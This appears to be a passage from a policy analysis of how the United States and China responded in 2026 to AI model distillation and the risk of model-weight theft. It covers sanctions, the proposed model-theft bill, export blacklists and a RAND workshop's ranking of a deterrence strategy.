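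Making model theft an intelligence priority directs American agencies to look for thieves, which may raise the chance of catching one, but it doesn't specify how a thief would be punished. The National Cyber Strategy and the military's policy on deterring cyberattacks don't specify this either. *AI Security Priorities* treats them as frameworks that the government could extend to AI. Until the government does so, a foreign intelligence service has to guess whether copying a private company's model would lead to sanctions, criminal charges or only a protest.

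No official statement from late 2026 appears to have filled this gap. The closest came in October, when a State Department spokesman announced sanctions over trade secrets stolen from Google and called such theft a serious threat to national security. A closed model's weights would almost certainly count as a trade secret, so the same law could apply to them. But he was explaining a penalty for a past theft, not warning states against future ones.

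### From accusations to threats

American officials have been much more specific about distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published evidence that Chinese companies were systematically extracting abilities from their models, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. In a memo on April 23, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, accused foreign entities, based mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models.

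According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the government promised in the memo to share information about the campaigns with American companies, help them develop defences, and "explore a range of measures to hold foreign actors accountable". The first two promises concern denial and the last concerns punishment, though promising to explore measures doesn't commit the government to using them. The next day the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing.

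The threats became more explicit in July, after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese labs that had built their models on "theft" and said the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. A day later Kratsios said Moonshot had built a sophisticated platform to copy Anthropic's Fable model while evading detection. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) recounts both statements. In September several American agencies issued a joint advisory repeating the charge of industrial-scale distillation.

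The public evidence for these accusations is limited. Just Security, which favours sanctions, concedes that the debate has rested mostly on disclosures by the companies that say they were copied, and that outsiders cannot tell how much any particular Chinese lab depends on distillation. Bessent's watermarks may be good evidence, but if they are only habits of phrasing, a model could also have picked them up from AI-written text on the web.

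### A bill with optional sanctions

A bill before Congress would create a regular procedure for such accusations. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it on April 15, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 0 a week later (The Lobby, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026).

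The government would have 180 days to identify who carried out "model extraction attacks" on American models and which middlemen supplied the fake accounts. It would report to Congress 30 days later, with annual updates for three years. It would also publish a list of attackers. A committee of officials would then vote on whether to add them to the Entity List, an export blacklist that bars American companies from supplying listed firms without a licence. The president could also choose to freeze their assets.

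It is unclear how far the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) would help against the theft of weights. The bill's opening statement of opinion includes weights among the things that foreign entities acquire through extraction attacks, but distillation doesn't obtain weights, and that statement carries no penalties. The bill's sanctions would apply to a hacker who copied the weights only if the legal definition of an extraction attack covered ordinary break-ins.

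An essay in Just Security defends leaving the sanctions optional. A president who can delay sanctions, or drop them in return for better behaviour, has something to bargain with, and mandatory sanctions would take that away. This is a good argument if the Chinese labs believe the president would use the power. If they don't, the word "may" in the bill gives them another reason for doubt. The essay acknowledges that American responses to Chinese theft of intellectual property have long been disappointing.

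The bill does not appear to have become law. In spring, Just Security suggested that Congress might attach it to the annual defence bill. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed versions of the defence bill by mid-October, when Cooper and Burke (2026) compared them in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*. But in mid-November, Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) still urged the government to pass the model theft act and blacklist the labs involved.

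A second bill would support denial by having NIST develop guidance for companies on resisting distillation, according to Johnson (2026), *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*.

### What the United States actually did

No government appears to have imposed sanctions on a Chinese lab for distillation in 2026. The United States did impose other penalties and restrictions on Chinese technology companies and their suppliers.

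| Measure | Against whom | Status at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Export blacklist | DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms | Approved by an official panel, then held back |
| Financial sanctions for copying models | Chinese AI labs | Threatened in July, apparently not imposed |
| Financial sanctions for stealing Google's secrets | A start-up and four investment entities | Imposed in October |
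| Ban on use by federal civilian agencies | Chinese AI companies in general | Ordered in October |
| Licences for large amounts of overseas computing power | Chinese companies | In force since November 19 |
| Export blacklist over the risk of chip diversion | Seven companies in Southeast Asia | Announced in November |

*US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration held back the large blacklisting to avoid friction with Beijing. The list also included CXMT, which makes memory chips, so distillation can't have been the reason for every name on it. Still, the decision resembles those of 2018 and 2025, when officials reportedly protected trade talks by shelving penalties for hacking.

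The sanctions over Google's secrets are the clearest case of punishment for stealing AI technology. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, took thousands of confidential pages, some about the design of the company's AI chips. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) reports that in 2023 he founded a company in Shanghai and got seed money from MiraclePlus, a Beijing venture capital firm. The sanctions target Ding's company and four entities connected with MiraclePlus. They freeze the investment funds' American assets and bar Americans from investing significant sums in the funds, according to the Treasury notice reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026).

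Penalising the investor as well as the thief makes sense, because a venture fund that wants access to dollars has much more to lose than a convicted engineer's start-up. Other funds may now ask harder questions about where a founder's technology came from, but that wouldn't affect an intelligence service, which doesn't need venture capital.

The sanctions also came slowly, about two years and seven months after Ding's arrest in March 2024, by which time a stolen frontier model would have been long out of date. A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage as well as trade secret theft, but the judge threw out the espionage verdict for lack of evidence that he had acted for the Chinese government's benefit, according to Nasz Dziennik's *USA* (2026). In September the court sentenced him to a year in prison. If prosecutors could not prove a state's involvement with the suspect in custody in California,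 they would find it harder still with a hacker they had not caught.

The November restrictions had less to do with copying. The US Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and six others because of a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users, according to the rule as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). The licensing rule restricts Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres whether or not the companies have copied anything.

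These choices suggest that the administration would accept some friction with China to protect the American lead in computing power, but had not done so to punish distillation. The chip restrictions apply to Chinese labs regardless of how they behave, so they give the labs no reason to stop distilling.

### The defences seem to have had more effect

Some evidence suggests that denial slowed the copying. Z.ai fell behind on its plan to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026, partly because American companies had improved their safeguards against distillation, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The new limits on overseas computing could delay the model into 2027. Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas computing.

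This evidence comes from a few anonymous people, and a company that misses a deadline may prefer to blame American safeguards rather than its own engineers. Z.ai also released a smaller model that month, which it says matches much larger ones. Even so, the safeguards apparently delayed a product within a year of when the American companies published their evidence in February, and nobody had to risk a trade deal to use them.

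American AI companies could probably do more to deny copiers success if they shared more information about distillation. Just Security reports that they have shared little for fear of antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. It recommends that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission declare narrow sharing acceptable, as they did for cybersecurity information in 2014. Such a statement would also help against weight theft if it let one laboratory quickly warn the others about an intruder's methods.

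Denial can also cut off users it was not aimed at. On June 12 the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreigner could use two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all its customers (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The department later lifted the requirement.

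### China's counter-threat and its own planned law

China's commerce ministry answered the September advisory with its own threat on September 9. It said it would take "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese AI companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique. It also said China was willing to discuss the matter, since the two presidents had agreed to AI talks between their governments.

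In July the ministry had offered a more specific defence, reported in *China slams US’ planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026) by Global Times, a state-run newspaper. It pointed out that leading Chinese and American models had come out close together, which would leave little time for copying. This is a reasonable objection to the idea that Chinese labs simply copy finished products, but it does not rule out distillation late in a model's development or from earlier American models.

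The September warning was itself an attempt at deterrence by punishment, and its effect is as hard to judge as that of any other such attempt. The United States has not sanctioned a lab for distillation since then, but it had not done so before either. Beijing expressed strong opposition to the Google-related sanctions that the United States imposed in October, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that the ministry also protested against the order to federal agencies. Neither measure was officially a response to distillation, so neither clearly met the condition in China's threat.

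China is also considering making it a national security offence, with tougher penalties, to leak or steal its companies' proprietary AI technology. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that officials discussed this with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, along with limits on foreign access to China's best models. *China Could Restrict Global Access to Alibaba and ByteDance AI Models* (2026) notes that the proposals, described by unnamed sources, might cover only future models and may never take effect.

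Such a law could deter an engineer in Hangzhou who was thinking of selling a model's weights. It would do little to deter a foreign hacker, because Chinese courts could bring one to trial no more easily than American courts can try Chinese officers. But China would find it more awkward to describe the theft of American weights as an ordinary commercial matter.

### Why distillation is a weak guide to weight theft

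People disagree about whether distillation is wrong. Fedasiuk points out that every AI lab uses the technique, and that American labs distil their own models and Chinese open-weight ones. He would punish the large-scale fraud that some Chinese labs use to get access, but not distillation itself. Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, observes that the ownership of the data in AI systems is also disputed. Breaking into a network and copying a secret file is much more clearly illegal, at least under the law of the victim's country, so a government that hesitated to punish distillation might still punish weight theft.

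Distillation also takes a large number of queries, often sent through many accounts over a long period. The company being copied can notice the pattern, close accounts and change how its model answers. A threat made halfway through a campaign can still prevent some of the copying, but it is then partly compellence (making someone stop what they have already started), which is usually harder than deterrence. A weight thief may need only one successful transfer, and a threat made after that is too late to prevent the theft.

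A distilled model has some of the original's abilities, but the copier still has to do much of the work. Fedasiuk credits DeepSeek's efficient R1 model mainly to a change in training method, and Moonshot's teams of cooperating AI agents to Moonshot's own research. He expects that ending distillation would slow Chinese progress but not stop it. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) wants policymakers to establish how much distillation contributes before they add restrictions. A thief who stole a model's weights would get all of its abilities, and so would have a stronger reason than a distiller to accept punishment.

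The companies accused of copying want customers abroad, which makes them easier to hurt than an intelligence service. But punishing them would hurt Americans too. Just Security notes that blacklisting would oblige American cloud providers to screen their customers, and that full sanctions would raise hard legal questions for American firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia's chief executive has said that American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that beat American ones on price. The more American businesses depend on those models, the more harm the United States would do to itself by carrying out a threat to sanction their makers, whether the offence is distillation or the theft of weights.

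### A high score from a small workshop

Some experts think that the government's silence about weights is the most important gap in AI security. *AI Security Priorities*, which RAND and the security company Irregular published in July 2026, ranks a national AI deterrence strategy first in importance among 68 proposed projects. (A label at the head of the relevant section says "#10", but the paper's ranking tables put it first.)

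The researchers interviewed senior experts to collect ideas, then held a workshop where 14 people from industry, government and civil society refined and scored them. Seven other experts judged how hard each project would be. The deterrence strategy scored an average of 46.89 for importance on a scale from −10 to 100. Participants disagreed about it more than usual. The standard deviation of its importance ratings, which were given on a five-point scale, was 1.12, compared with an average of 0.89.

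With only fourteen participants, the exact ranking deserves little weight. If two of them had rated the strategy two points lower, its average would have fallen by almost 0.3 on the five-point scale. The researchers also chose whom to invite, so a different group of specialists might have preferred other projects. The result is good evidence that some well-informed people take the idea seriously, but it doesn't show that deterrence would work, which the workshop wasn't asked to assess.

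The strategy did much worse on cost-effectiveness, which compares a project's importance with the effort it needs and how much others are already doing. It scored 0.18, outside the top ten. The paper says that a strategy would need no new technology, but only senior officials could lead the work, and they would have to get several departments and the intelligence agencies to agree. No office is currently responsible for the work.

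The paper discloses several commercial interests. Two of the three authors from Irregular own shares in the company, whose staff also helped design the interviews and the workshop. Irregular sells security tests and audits, and the paper recommends more of both. Another author co-founded a company that makes tools for monitoring AI agents, which the paper also recommends. RAND gave independent reviewers the full disclosure and asked them to look for bias in the method and the recommendations.

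These interests matter less for the deterrence strategy than for the paper's advice on audits, because Irregular wouldn't profit directly from sanctions. It could still benefit indirectly if the government treated AI models as strategic assets and spent more on protecting them. RAND, a think tank, also has an interest, because the paper's first suggestion for the strategy is more research by think tanks and universities.

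### A secret plan and a vaguer warning

The paper proposes a mostly classified plan to guide officials after an attack and a vaguer public statement to warn potential attackers. The plan would cover weight theft, sabotage, attacks on suppliers and the coercion of staff, and would match the severity of the response to the offence.

Before writing a deterrence policy, the government would need to know which penalties existing law allows and how rivals would interpret different warnings. It would also have to decide what companies must do to protect themselves and what help they can expect when a foreign state targets them.

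A secret plan can't deter a thief who has never heard of it, but it could make retaliation faster and more likely, and a thief might come to expect that. In the earlier example of a $10 billion model with a 5% chance of theft, the government had a 30% chance of retaliating against an identified thief, and the thief had to expect a loss of $3.75 billion to be deterred. If a plan raised the chance of retaliation to 60%, and the thief knew it, a loss of about $1.9 billion would be enough.

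The paper acknowledges the familiar risks of a public warning, which can be too rigid or too vague and can advertise how valuable the models are. It adds that American investigators usually identify who is behind major cyber operations but find this harder to prove in public, so the plan would have to cover what to do when the accused state denies everything. It also warns that if there is no strategy, the government might still retaliate after a serious theft and risk escalation without having had the benefit of a warning.

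According to the paper, deterrence is unlikely to be perfect, but even partial success in making attacks rarer and less severe would be worthwhile. Partial success is less reassuring against the theft of model weights than against sabotage, because a thief needs to copy the weights only once.

The paper argues that adversaries have little to fear because the United States has not declared any consequences, but this explanation may also be incomplete. Officials did threaten consequences over distillation, and an official panel approved blacklisting DeepSeek, but the administration then held back. Officials would again have to choose whether to impose penalties after a theft of weights, unless the president had agreed beforehand to specific ones, including some that could upset a trade deal.
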